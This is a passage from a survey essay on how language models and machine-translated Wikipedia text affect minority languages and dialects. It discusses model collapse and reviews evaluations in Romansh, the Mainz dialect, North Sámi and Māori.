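Wikipedia also influences which other texts developers collect. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, note that engineers trained a widely used language sorter on Wikipedia. The sorter divides Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, by language. If a language's Wikipedia is written in a poor imitation of that language, the sorter may learn to recognise the imitation rather than the language itself.

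The Wikipedia in Scots, a close relative of English, opened in 2005. In August 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had created nearly 23,000 of its articles, about a third of the total. That figure is a count from Wikipedia's records of who created each page, and it does not measure how bad each article was. Nicolás Rivero, a reporter for Quartz, described the articles as English with a put-on Scottish accent. Robert McColl Millar, a linguist at the University of Aberdeen, said they showed very limited knowledge of modern or older Scots.

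People had complained about the site long before. In 2008 a newspaper's literary editor called it "an absolute parody at worst", while the director of the Scots dictionary defended it as proof that Scots was doing well. Few fluent speakers were writing for the site at the time. After 2020 Scots speakers and other Wikipedia editors reviewed the articles and deleted most of the teenager's work, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. The teenager had meant well, had plenty of spare time, and had produced that work alone and without a language model.

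Although Greenlandic has official status and roughly 60,000 speakers, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions agreed on 12 September 2025 to close the Greenlandic one. A committee member gave the reasons in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. People had filled pages with output from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate. Much of this text was nonsense that could misrepresent the language, and the only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete it. People in Greenland also seemed to dislike the project.

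The lack of a community seems to have mattered at least as much as the machine text in the decision to close the edition. Wikimedia's volunteers made that decision, and their explanation does not mention any ruling by a Greenlandic standards body. They acted to protect the language's norms largely because so few Greenlanders were doing so on the site. Closing the edition does not remove its articles from datasets that developers had already downloaded.

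Jacob Judah's article *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025) reports that volunteers who edit Wikipedia in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are the editors' judgements of pages they know. The magazine did its own audit of Wikipedia in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences had machine-translated portions.

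*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) uses a more mechanical test. The test flags a Wikipedia article if it was created with the site's built-in translation tool, which leaves a tag, or by an account whose name ends in "bot". It also flags an article if such accounts make up more than half of its recent editors. It flagged 44 of 106 articles (41.5%) in Swahili, compared with 15% in Hindi and 7% or less in most European editions. The test can err by flagging a translation that a fluent editor has carefully corrected, or by missing text pasted in from another translation tool. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers, so the problem also affects widely spoken languages.

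Tatariya and colleagues audited every edition of Wikipedia except English, using filters that engineers normally apply to messy web pages. The filters removed text in the wrong alphabet, exact copies and near-copies, which together made up 29% of articles and 12% of characters. The exact-copy filter alone removed almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition's 33,819 articles, and many of those removed contained only the word for "Reference". An earlier study had traced 99% of the articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, to bots, and the near-copy filter removed 80% of them.

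These filters detect repetition but not bad grammar. Many of the Scots teenager's articles would probably have passed, since they used the right alphabet and covered different subjects. Small languages did not always do badly. Of the editions in the languages with the least data, 113 ranked in the top of four quality tiers. Basque has a language academy and a standard form, but its edition ranked in the third tier because so many of its articles resemble each other.

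Removing poor articles can also leave a small language with too little text. Tatariya and colleagues trained small models on raw and filtered Wikipedia text in 50 languages and had them sort sentences by topic. Most scores barely changed, and the Cebuano score improved by 12%. The score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language with only 13,000 articles, fell after filtering removed more than half of them. When the researchers started from an existing multilingual model instead, the filtered Acehnese text worked better than the raw text. A model that can sort sentences by topic may still be unable to write a correct one.

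### How machine text comes back as training data

A model's mistakes can return to it through the web:

1. A developer collects the available text, mistakes included, and trains a model.
2. People use the model to write or translate. It favours common wording and sometimes invents words. The Tartu translator, for instance, rendered "main road" in the article about the Oslo protest as *åejviehaerniem*, which means nothing in South Sámi.
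3. Some users publish the result without asking a fluent speaker to check it.
4. Another developer collects the web again and cannot easily tell which pages a machine wrote.
5. The next model sees the first model's favourite forms more often, and becomes more likely to use them.

How fast this happens depends on how much human text there is. *Synthetic* text is text that a machine generated, and its share of a corpus is

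synthetic share = generated words / (human words + generated words)

If the human text and the synthetic text have different error rates, the combined rate is their weighted average:

combined error rate = (1 − synthetic share) × human error rate + synthetic share × machine error rate

The corpus sizes and human error rates in this illustrative table come from Wiechetek and colleagues, but the figure of 500,000 generated words and both machine error rates are invented.

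| | South Sámi | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| Human words | 2 million | 2.7 billion |
| Generated words added | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Synthetic share | 20% | about 0.02% |
| Spelling error rate before | 9.02% | 0.65% |
| After, if 15% of generated words are misspelled | 10.2% | 0.65% |
| After, if 2% of generated words are misspelled | 7.6% | 0.65% |

The first South Sámi result is 80% of 9.02 plus 20% of 15, or about 10.22. The Icelandic rate stays the same to two decimal places whatever the machine does. The South Sámi corpus is also small, at half a million words. Even at 100 words each, the 23,000 Scots articles would contain 2.3 million.

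In the last row, the machine's text has fewer spelling errors than the human text, so the corpus improves by this measure, but its grammar could still become less varied. Suppose human writers use one construction 70% of the time and another 30%, and the model always picks the more common one. When a fifth of the corpus is synthetic, the more common construction accounts for 76% of uses. After four additions of the same size and no new human writing, half of the corpus is synthetic and the figure is 85%, even if the synthetic text contains no misspellings. Wiechetek and colleagues expect something like this for possession, where the form they reject is common in the existing text.

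Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues (2024), in *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning*, warn that machines may come to produce most of the online text in Indigenous languages. Linguists and learners could then no longer trust web pages as a source of the authentic language. This could happen without anyone intending it. The warning is a forecast, but the Inuktitut and Swahili figures suggest that machines already produce much of the text on some Wikipedias.

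### Models trained on their own output

Researchers use the term *model collapse* for different kinds of damage that occur when models learn from the output of earlier models. Some mean that rare forms disappear, others that a model's errors keep growing, and others that more data helps less than it should.

A rare word can disappear from generated text by chance, even if the model has no bias against it. Suppose *voepsijeslaakan* occurs three times in the two-million-word corpus, and a model reproduces every word at exactly its natural frequency. In 500,000 generated words, the adverb would occur 0.75 times on average, with a 47% chance of not occurring at all. If a developer trained the next model only on that output, the word could be lost after one generation. If the developer also kept the original corpus, the three examples would remain in a somewhat larger training corpus.

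The main reply to warnings about model collapse is that developers can avoid it by continuing to train on real text alongside synthetic text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when synthetic text is added to the real text instead of replacing it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) summarises other work in which adding new human data at each round also prevented collapse. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even with a mixture of real and synthetic data, and suggests that models may need fresh real data in every round. Part of this disagreement comes from how collapse is defined. The 2024 paper counts it as avoided if a model's error stops growing, but even then each additional page of training data can improve the model less than it would in a corpus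 without synthetic text.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that small languages will suffer first under any of the definitions. Generating text is cheap enough that people in poorer communities can do it almost as easily as anyone else, but how much human writing gets published depends more on money. The synthetic share will therefore be higher in their languages, even if the total is small. Using a simplified mathematical model from earlier research, they show that cutting a model's error tenfold takes ten times as much text if the data is clean, but a hundred times as much if a tenth of it is synthetic.

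South Sámi cannot supply even ten times as much text, so the exact multiple hardly matters for that language. Jarvis and colleagues add that a community may feel it has to publish synthetic text anyway, because otherwise its language's share of the data will shrink as other languages add more text.

Jarvis and colleagues' experimental evidence is much weaker than their argument. They measured how well GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicted sentences in several languages, then added generated samples and measured again. The languages moved closer together on this measure, which they take as a sign that collapse makes text more uniform. But the largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, neither of which is short of text. GPT-2 also learned mainly from English, so we can infer little from its Albanian results about what a modern multilingual model would do. Jarvis and colleagues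 call the result preliminary and complain that most research on collapse has used theoretical models, tightly controlled datasets or major languages.

They also consider reasons for optimism. Users normally tell a model which language to write in, which should stop it from switching entirely to English. Human languages also go through a similar process, since each generation learns from the output of the last. Experiments show that this process can make a language more regular and easier to learn, but that people can also lose distinctions unless someone keeps reintroducing them. In a large language, millions of speakers reintroduce them without thinking about it.

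Holding the synthetic share of a South Sámi corpus at 20% would take perhaps fifty writers. For every 500,000 words that machines added, they would have to write two million new ones, or 40,000 each, about the length of a short novel. The alternative is to keep machine text out, which requires recognising it. Jarvis and colleagues warn that automatic detectors can mistake unusual human writing for machine output, and writers of a small language produce plenty of unusual writing. Keeping human text also keeps its mistakes. The reply to the alarm about model collapse shows that a model can go on resembling the people who wrote the corpus, but that won't satisfy a teacher who thinks those people got the grammar wrong.

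### Synthetic text in dialects

Dialects have even less written text than standard varieties, so builders have a strong reason to generate some. In *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, Zaghouani (2026) agrees that a language model can draft dictionary entries from real examples, group similar recordings and suggest labels for a person to check. But the model learned mostly from prestigious varieties, and each draft may replace a dialect form with the standard one. Zaghouani calls this *prestige drift*. It happens as people repeatedly process a text, and any single replacement may be too small for an editor to notice.

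Arabic is the main example, since Modern Standard Arabic dominates formal writing while people speak regional dialects. A Gulf Arabic speaker may write *chinna*, matching their pronunciation, where a common spelling scheme for dialects has *kinna*. If a builder stores only *kinna*, nobody can later tell which speakers said *ch*. Zaghouani therefore wants builders to keep the original spelling, the normalised spelling and the rule that connects them.

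Most of his twelve guidelines follow the same principle of keeping changes reversible. Builders should label synthetic text and store it separately from human text. They should also work with community members to list distinctive dialect forms, then check in each release whether those forms have become rarer. Native speakers should review everything, and the builder should record their disagreements as evidence of variation instead of settling them. This would address much of the complaint about GramDivvun, whose corrections can hide the fact that southern speakers have their own way of saying "I was not".

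Zaghouani's paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. As an example, he suggests capping synthetic text at 20% of a large dataset, but he does not derive the number. For a dialect with two million words, the cap would allow the 500,000 generated words in the illustration above and the resulting shift from 70% to 76%. A limit on particular forms might protect a dialect better than a limit on total words. The guidelines also bind only people who build dialect resources and choose to follow them, so they would not have stopped anyone from pasting Google Translate output into the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

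### Do speakers follow the machine?

So far the changes are in text. *Drift* is a change in how people use a language because of exposure to machine output. It is harder to demonstrate because people also pick up new words from each other.

The best-known evidence concerns English. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, transcribed about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of academic institutions. After the release of ChatGPT, speakers used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more than earlier trends would predict. Some may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. In a later version, the researchers added conversational podcasts, where this is less likely, and found a rise there too. This is good evidence that vocabulary can spread from a model into speech, at least among people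 who give talks and record podcasts, but it does not show a change in grammar.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) gives more direct evidence about writing. It reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics from their own cultures, with and without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing. The experiment shows what people accept while a tool is offering them words, but not whether they would write differently a month later without the tool.

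For small languages, the case rests mostly on reasoning. Wiechetek and colleagues argue that machine translation can reinforce a shift towards the majority language, because translators in a bilingual society already find it hard to notice when a sentence follows Norwegian patterns. They give examples of such sentences but did not measure speakers' language before and after they used a tool. The argument is plausible because a South Sámi learner who reads an odd phrase on a screen may have nobody nearby to ask, whereas an English speaker who reads "delve" too often still hears many people who don't use it.

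Measuring drift in South Sámi would also be harder than in English. "Delve" was a useful marker because ChatGPT used it far more often than people did. A South Sámi model that copies Norwegian sentence patterns makes the same mistakes as a bilingual person who has never used a model, so a rise in those patterns could come from the model, from school or from Norwegian television. The translator's invented words would be a better marker, because nobody could have learned *åejviehaerniem* from older speakers.

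## Controlled tests of dialect, standard and cultural content

What a model writes is easier to test than how it changes the people who read it. A tester can give several models the same request and compare the results with an answer that a competent person wrote beforehand. The clearest experiment of this kind on a minority language comes from Switzerland and concerns Romansh. Romansh has six written forms, so a model can produce readable text in the wrong form for its readers.

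### Six ways to write Romansh

Between 40,000 and 60,000 people speak Romansh, a Romance language of the Alpine canton of Graubünden. Five regions each have a written variety with its own spelling and literature, and people from distant valleys often cannot understand each other. In the 1980s the linguist Heinrich Schmid created a sixth written variety, Rumantsch Grischun, which nobody speaks as a first language. He compared the regional varieties and picked the forms that the largest number of speakers would understand.

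| Variety | Share of speakers | "I didn't say that" |
|---|---|---|
| Sursilvan | about 50% | *Quei hai jeu buca detg.* |
| Vallader | 20% | *Quai nun haja dit.* |
| Puter | 12% | *Que nu d'heja dit.* |
| Surmiran | 10% | *Chegl vaia betg detg.* |
| Sutsilvan | 3% | *Quegl ve jou betga getg.* |
| Rumantsch Grischun | constructed | *Quai n'hai jau betg ditg.* |

Schmid's method resembled Mitxelena's for Basque, but his standard did much worse in schools. In 2003 the cantonal parliament voted to publish Romansh schoolbooks only in Rumantsch Grischun. The first schools began teaching children to read and write in it in 2007/08, according to Standeskanzlei Graubünden's *Evaluation des Projektes „Rumantsch Grischun in der Schule“* (2011). Many municipalities volunteered as pioneers. In two of the pioneer areas, residents then launched local initiatives to bring back the regional variety, according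 to a court judgment reproduced by Omnilex.

The parliament took up the question again in December 2011 (minutes of the Canton of Graubünden, 2011) and once more allowed schoolbooks in the regional varieties. Some municipalities then announced plans to switch back, while others, such as Laax, kept the standard (Swissinfo's *Romansh dialects carry the day in Graubünden*). Federal and cantonal offices still publish in Rumantsch Grischun. Most speakers can at best read it, but most of the Romansh that is easy to find online is written in it.

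### Asking for Sutsilvan

A fair test needs a good translation in every variety. For *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2025) hired professional translators who were native speakers of the regional Romansh varieties and told them not to use AI. Two linguists from Lia Rumantscha, a Romansh language organisation, reviewed a sample and sent comments to all the translators. The test set has 998 passages of news, fiction, social media posts and transcribed speech.

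In the main experiment, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, gave models the German version of these passages and asked for each Romansh variety by name. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how much of a translation's wording also occurs in the reference translation. A program takes all the runs of one, two, three and four words in the translation and works out what share of each the reference contains (p₁ to p₄). Then it combines them:

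BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference. With shares of 70%, 50%, 35% and 25% and no penalty, the score is about 42. BLEU is a crude measure because a good translation in different words can score badly. It suits this experiment because the varieties have so few word forms in common; the Sutsilvan and Rumantsch Grischun sentences in the table above share no words.

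Vamvas and colleagues compared every translation with the references in all six varieties, not only the requested one. They put the scores in a grid called a confusion matrix, with a row for each requested variety and a column for each set of references. If a model follows instructions, the highest score in the Sutsilvan row should be in the Sutsilvan column. These are two of the six columns from that row:

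| Model asked for Sutsilvan | Score against Sutsilvan references | Score against Rumantsch Grischun references |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.8 | 16.3 |
| The researchers' own fine-tuned model | 40.5 | 9.0 |

The last row shows that good Sutsilvan overlaps with Rumantsch Grischun, the constructed standard, by about 9 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored three times that when asked for Sutsilvan, so its output was mostly closer to the standard. It was not good Rumantsch Grischun either, since the model scored 39.8 when asked for that variety directly. A second matrix in the paper gives 10.6 and 22.0 for the Sutsilvan request without explaining the difference, but the conclusion is the same. Gemini also drifted towards Rumantsch Grischun when asked for Surmiran, and its Puter was marginally closer to Vallader,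 the neighbouring variety.

Later models do better. Gemini 3 Pro matched the requested variety in all six cases, though for Sutsilvan by less than a point. It scored 45.3 for Rumantsch Grischun, 37.1 for Sursilvan and only 27.1 for Surmiran. When asked for Sutsilvan, Gemini 3.7 Flash still wrote text that was closer to Rumantsch Grischun. Even Gemini 3 Pro remains far below the fine-tuned model, despite the improvement from 10 to 17 points. Google and its competitors have since released stronger models that this experiment does not cover, and they may not make the same mistakes.

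The same models can read all six varieties. Gemini 3.7 Flash's translations into German scored 93.3 out of 100 for Sutsilvan and 94.3 for Rumantsch Grischun on an automatic measure of meaning. A company that tested only translation out of Romansh would conclude that its model handled Sutsilvan nearly as well as the standard.

### Human Romansh and machine German

The fine-tuned model is small by current standards. Vamvas and colleagues started from NLLB, a translation model that Meta had released for 200 languages but not Romansh, and trained it on pairs of matching German and Romansh texts. Few such pairs exist, so they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make more, in two ways:

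1. They took German text and had Gemini translate it into Romansh.
2. They took about 140 million words of existing Romansh, from sources such as web pages, news and schoolbooks, and had Gemini translate it into German.

They then trained separate models on each kind of data. The model trained without any machine-made pairs scored 29.2 for Sutsilvan, which beat Gemini 3 Pro. Adding pairs of the first kind lowered the score to about 12, while adding pairs of the second kind raised it to over 40. The second approach worked best in all six varieties.

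This is because the model learns to write Gemini's Romansh in the first method, while in the second it learns from Romansh written by people, and any mistakes Gemini makes are in the German. A variety detector recognised only 17% of the passages Gemini had supposedly written in Sutsilvan as Sutsilvan. A Sutsilvan dictionary contained fewer than 60% of the words in them, compared with 88.5% of the words in real Sutsilvan text.

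This complicates the advice to limit synthetic text. In both training sets, more than 90% of the words belonged to pairs in which a machine had written one half. A cap on the total synthetic share would not distinguish between the two sets, although one ruined the model's Sutsilvan and the other greatly improved it. A rule about which language the machine may write would distinguish between them, and would also sustain demand for people who write Romansh.

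Politics affected the training data too. Sources wholly in Rumantsch Grischun supplied about two-thirds of the 140 million words, so a model that reflected the amount of text available in each variety would favour one that few people actively use. The data also included schoolbooks in the five regional varieties, and those books would probably not exist if the 2003 decision had stood.

### The seventeen raters

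Scores based on shared words do not measure how natural a translation sounds, so Vamvas and colleagues also recruited 18 native speakers to compare translations by Gemini 3 Pro, two versions of the fine-tuned model and the human translators. The raters did not know which translation came from which source. The researchers discarded some ratings because raters disagreed too much, which left results from 17 people.

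Raters found one fine-tuned version more fluent than Gemini 3 Pro in 63% of passages and less fluent in 15%. Gemini did worst in Sutsilvan and best in Rumantsch Grischun, as in the automatic test. Human translations did better than the same fine-tuned version in 53% of passages and worse in 23%. Raters also preferred the fine-tuned versions to Gemini for accuracy, but they agreed with each other less on this.

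The result depends on very few raters. For Vallader, one person supplied all the fluency ratings and another all the accuracy ratings. At least three of the raters also co-authored the test set, so they may have recognised some of the human translations. This could have raised the human translations' scores, but it could not have helped the fine-tuned model against Gemini.

Lia Rumantscha's linguists reviewed the reference translations, one of its staff co-wrote both papers, and the finished translator is on its website. It therefore helped write the translations used to test its own translator. Without its help, people who know less about Romansh would have written them, and the independent ratings support the automatic scores. Still, a speaker who disagreed with Lia Rumantscha about what counts as good Sutsilvan would find its view in both the test and the translator.

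### When a dialect has no fixed spelling

All five regional varieties of Romansh have agreed spellings. Many dialects don't, which puts them at a disadvantage even before a model learns their grammar.

Unpredictable spellings split into more tokens, the word pieces that a model processes. If people spell a dialect word four ways, the model also has to learn each spelling separately, from an average of a quarter of the word's examples.

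Writing is harder still, because each token is a separate choice. Suppose a model makes the right choice 98% of the time. It will get through a ten-word sentence without a mistake 82% of the time if each word is one token, but only 36% of the time if each word is five. (Real errors are not independent of each other, so this is only an illustration.)

Varied spelling can also lead a model to choose a less common word over a more common one. Suppose 60 of 100 writers use a dialect word, 15 in each of four spellings, and 40 use the standard word. A model that always writes the most probable form will choose the standard word, although most writers use the dialect word. If the four spellings begin with the same token, the model may choose the dialect word instead.

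Vamvas and colleagues mention tokens as one possible reason models read Romansh better than they write it. They suspect the competing standards matter more, but they tested neither explanation. Other researchers have tried to avoid tokens by training models on images of text, so that similar spellings look similar.

### The dialect of Mainz

People outside the German city of Mainz know its dialect mainly from televised carnival speeches. Its speakers spell the dialect's name both *Meenzerisch* and *Määnzerisch*. For *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) scanned a 1966 dictionary and turned it into a list of 2,351 words with definitions in standard German. They used 1,851 of these words to test twelve open models, which anyone can download.

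First the researchers gave each model a dialect word and asked for its meaning. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, got 6.27% right, or about 116 words. On a comparable test in English it got 91.69%. When the researchers gave the meaning and asked for the dialect word, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did best, with 1.51%, or about 28 words. When they first showed the models some sample entries, the best score for definitions rose to 9.24%.

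These scores are very poor. One reason is that a model that guesses from standard German will get some words wrong. *Aaweiderworschd*, for example, looks like the standard German for "worker's sausage" but means a pickled cucumber. The newest of the twelve models date from 2025, and the test did not include the leading commercial chatbots.

The test also uses one man's dictionary as the norm. Karl Schramm published it 60 years ago, and the dialect has been losing its distinctive words since. A thirty-year-old from Mainz may not know the entry *Schwollescheer*, which means the members of a cavalry troop. A model could improve its score by learning words that people no longer use, so a developer who wanted to help today's speakers would need a different list.

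### Correcting North Sámi

Grammar correction is a more direct test of norms, because a corrector has to decide what counts as a mistake. Pirinen and Wiechetek (2025), in *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages*, gave ChatGPT 101 sentences in North Sámi, the largest Sámi language, with about 20,000 speakers. They compared it with the North Sámi version of GramDivvun, whose rules linguists write by hand. They report two measures:

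precision = right corrections / all corrections the tool made

recall = right corrections / all errors in the text

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GramDivvun | 58% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 13% |

About five in six of ChatGPT's corrections were wrong. It replaced "manuscript" with "children" in a sentence about consultants, and it replaced "in this way" with an invented word, *dáidnalaččat*. Some of its explanations made no sense, such as advice to change a word to the identical word. GramDivvun also made mistakes, such as "correcting" the name Hijiri. But its developers can find and change the rule behind a mistake, whereas ChatGPT's mistakes followed no pattern that a user could learn to avoid.

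Pirinen and Wiechetek work in the group that makes GramDivvun, and they chose sentences with the kinds of error common in their own collection, which may have favoured their tool. They do not say which version of ChatGPT they used, and they note that the system changed drastically between writing the paper and submitting the final version. Their figures are weak evidence of how the chatbots of late 2026 perform. They suggest combining the two approaches by having a language model use the hand-written grammar, as chatbots already use calculators.

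One of ChatGPT's few successes shows how a test can build in a norm. The sentence "Who would have thought?" contained the verb form *livčče*, and both tools changed it to *livččii*. Pirinen and Wiechetek explain that *livčče* is a dialect form that the written standard doesn't use. The test counts the change as a correct repair, so a tool that kept *livčče* would have scored lower. A writer who uses *livčče* at home could reasonably say that the tools had removed a dialect form.

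### Māori

Test results in Māori vary widely by model. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, an undated report from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, describes trials of open models released up to mid-2024. The researchers wanted to know whether they could run a model on campus with the data under Māori control. Most of the models performed poorly, and several replied in English or repeated one word until they ran out of space. One translation model had learned its tokens from English text and could not write vowels with a macron, the line that marks a long vowel, so it turned *tāngata* ("people") into *tngata*.

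These trials were small and exploratory. The report's summary gives precise figures, such as 82% accuracy for one model, but the body does not show how they were calculated. The sample answers are more informative.

Commercial chatbots were already much better. In RNZ's *How will ChatGPT impact te reo Māori?* (2023), the Waikato computer scientist Te Taka Keegan called ChatGPT's Māori scarily good and worried that the language could shift towards ChatGPT's version of it. By 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could answer fluently in the standardised Māori of schools and national television, according to Glasswings' *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026).

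These chatbots would score well on a test that only checked whether their Māori was correct, but that test would not address Keegan's concern about dialects. He told Te Ao Māori News (2026) that much of the beauty of the language is in its dialects, and his university is backing a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Measuring how well chatbots handle dialects would require something like the Romansh matrix, with reference answers from several Māori dialects.

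### Local questions and translated ones

A model can use the right variety of a language and still answer like someone from outside the culture. The Waikato researchers included questions about Māori history and belief. When they asked one model in Māori who Ranginui was, it replied in English. It correctly identified him as the god of the sky, but said that people often depict him as a giant with a long beard and a flowing mane, which sounds more like Zeus. When asked about the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, the same model answered in Māori that the parties were the governments of India and Asia.

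The second answer is false, and any fact-checker would catch it. The error about the beard is harder to catch because the answer containing it is fluent and partly correct, and the checker has to know how Māori people portray Ranginui.

Whether a test can detect this sort of error depends on who wrote the questions. Many tests for small languages are translations. The Romansh passages were translated from English and include a notice about an art exhibition in West Hollywood and a complaint that iMessage isn't working over WiFi. Because every translator had the same content, the passages can be used to compare varieties of Romansh with each other and with more than 55 other languages. But a model could score well on them without knowing anything about Graubünden.

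Translation can also introduce errors. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, cites a team that had to correct four African-language versions of a widely used translation test.

The Waikato researchers instead wrote some questions from Māori texts, asking about the moon's role in ocean navigation and the names of double-hulled canoes. These questions are hard for a model trained mostly on translated English, and the result is a better measure of its usefulness to a Māori school. But nobody can compare the score with a score in Romansh.

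Local questions need local answers as well, and those can be contestable. One question asked about the role of a *korowai*, a cloak. The researchers expected the model to say that it keeps a person warm and is a sign of prestige. They had given the model an article about teaching, and Llama 3 answered, roughly, that a *korowai* honours skill and encourages excellence in learning. That answer doesn't match the key, but it may be a fair reading of the article. (Llama 3.1 gave an answer that seems to mean "chocolate".)

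A translated answer key can reward answers that reflect the majority's point of view. The list of regions that ChatGPT gave Wiechetek and colleagues for the South Sámi area would count as correct on a test translated from Norwegian. A test written by South Sámi speakers might mark it incomplete because it leaves out the reindeer-herding communities.

To separate knowledge from language, a tester could ask a model the same local question in South Sámi and Norwegian, then compare each reply with the local answer and the majority's answer. If the model gave the local answer only in Norwegian, it would have the local knowledge but be unable to use it in South Sámi. If it gave the majority's answer in both languages, improving its grammar would not fix the problem. Tests of this kind are still uncommon. Marivate cites SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, which treats cultural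 knowledge as a separate subject and found it largely absent from global tests.

### Who is qualified to judge

Someone who can read a language may still be unable to judge whether a chatbot's answer is natural, true and appropriate. Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, argues that the ability to build models for small languages has grown much faster than the supply of people who can check them. The title of Marivate's survey calls this the "annotation scarcity paradox". Of Africa's over 2,100 languages, at least 150 have some speech recognition, but a leading set of language-model tests covers only 64. The survey is a selective review by someone who works in the field. Its evidence is mostly African, but the tests from Europe and New Zealand have the same problem.

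The published Waikato report still contains the note "Te Taka: what are the answers like?" after one set of Māori answers, presumably because the writer was waiting for Keegan to judge them. Pirinen and Wiechetek ask whether a single North Sámi computational linguist should spend the day writing grammar rules, collecting and marking errors, or giving feedback to a chatbot. They lean towards writing rules but call it an open question.

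New models make the shortage worse. The Romansh raters supplied more than 10,000 judgements, but the only commercial model they rated was Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.7 Flash has only automatic scores. Sutsilvan had about 1,000 speakers in 2000, and three of them did all the rating. Calling them back every few months isn't realistic.

One way round this is to use another model as the judge. Bui and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to decide whether each definition of a Mainz word matched the dictionary, although Llama was also one of the models being tested and scored highest. They checked 100 of its decisions by hand. All 50 rejections were correct, but only 46 of the 50 acceptances were, so the scores are if anything slightly too high. Llama was, however, comparing two definitions in standard German, which it handles well. A model that recognises only six dialect words in a hundred could hardly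 judge a carnival speech in that dialect. Marivate warns that model judges were trained on the same unbalanced text as the models they assess, and often miss local nuances.

Marivate also suggests using statistical methods to pick out the passages that best distinguish good models from bad ones, so that three Sutsilvan speakers need not read hundreds of passages that every model gets right. These methods require a fair number of human ratings to begin with, which the smallest languages may lack. Marivate wants researchers to report who the judges were and what they were paid, and to stop treating disagreement between judges as noise.

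The Romansh study shows why the last point matters. The researchers discarded three sets of ratings, for Vallader fluency and Sursilvan accuracy, after finding low agreement and talking to the raters. Those raters may have misunderstood the task, or they may have had different ideas of good Vallader. In the second case, the study lost some of the variation it was designed to respect. The published account does not make clear which explanation is correct.

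### Which variety a model ought to write

The requests in the Romansh experiment always named a variety. In ordinary use, many people would just ask for "Romansh", and builders can't determine from a score which variety to give them. Rumantsch Grischun belongs to no region, but few people write it. Sursilvan would suit about half of the speakers and annoy many of the rest. Votes on which output people prefer could help, as long as the voters speak the varieties concerned.

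Raters were told to give a passage in the Vallader test 0 out of 6 for fluency if it was entirely in Puter, however good the Puter was. That makes sense for testing whether a model follows the request. But the two varieties are close. When the test set's makers ran a variety detector on 960 Puter passages by human translators, it labelled 214 of them as Vallader. Someone from the Puter area might well prefer good Vallader to clumsy Puter, and this test would not reveal that preference.

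A teacher who asks for Sutsilvan and gets something close to Rumantsch Grischun can't use it in class, but a school in Laax, which chose to keep Rumantsch Grischun, might find the same text a reasonable first draft. Even the Sutsilvan references use a spelling that was disputed. It goes back to Giuseppe Gangale, who met opposition when he introduced it in the 1940s. The fine-tuned model's score of 40.5 measures how closely its output matches the version of Sutsilvan that came out of that dispute.

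## Case reports: systems built by language communities

A community that builds its own language tool still has to choose which variety the tool will use, and it needs people who can tell whether the result is right. Three Māori projects have handled this differently. Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the far north of New Zealand, built a speech recogniser and several synthetic voices. Te Taka Keegan's group at the University of Waikato built a voice for its region's dialect. On the east coast of the North Island, a group that includes Barry Soutar, who runs a technology company, set out to train Microsoft's tools on the Nāti dialect.

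Outsiders may barely hear the differences between Māori dialects. The standard spelling of "to listen" is *whakarongo*, and *wh* usually sounds like *f*. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) lists regional versions, including *hakarongo* among the Ngāpuhi in the north, *whakarono* among the Tūhoe and *whakaroko* among the Ngāi Tahu.

| | Te Hiku Media | Waikato-Maniapoto voice | Nāti project |
|---|---|---|---|
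| Who chose the variety | A meeting of elders in 2013 | Keegan | Soutar's group |
| Who rules on correctness | Two or three language specialists on the staff | The speaker, a linguist and a professional evaluator | Unstated |
| Who controls release | Te Hiku, which five tribes own | Keegan's team, in talks with three tribes | Unstated; the tools run on Microsoft's cloud |
| Reported word error rate | 10% (recogniser) | 6.78% (voice) | None |

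### Te Hiku Media

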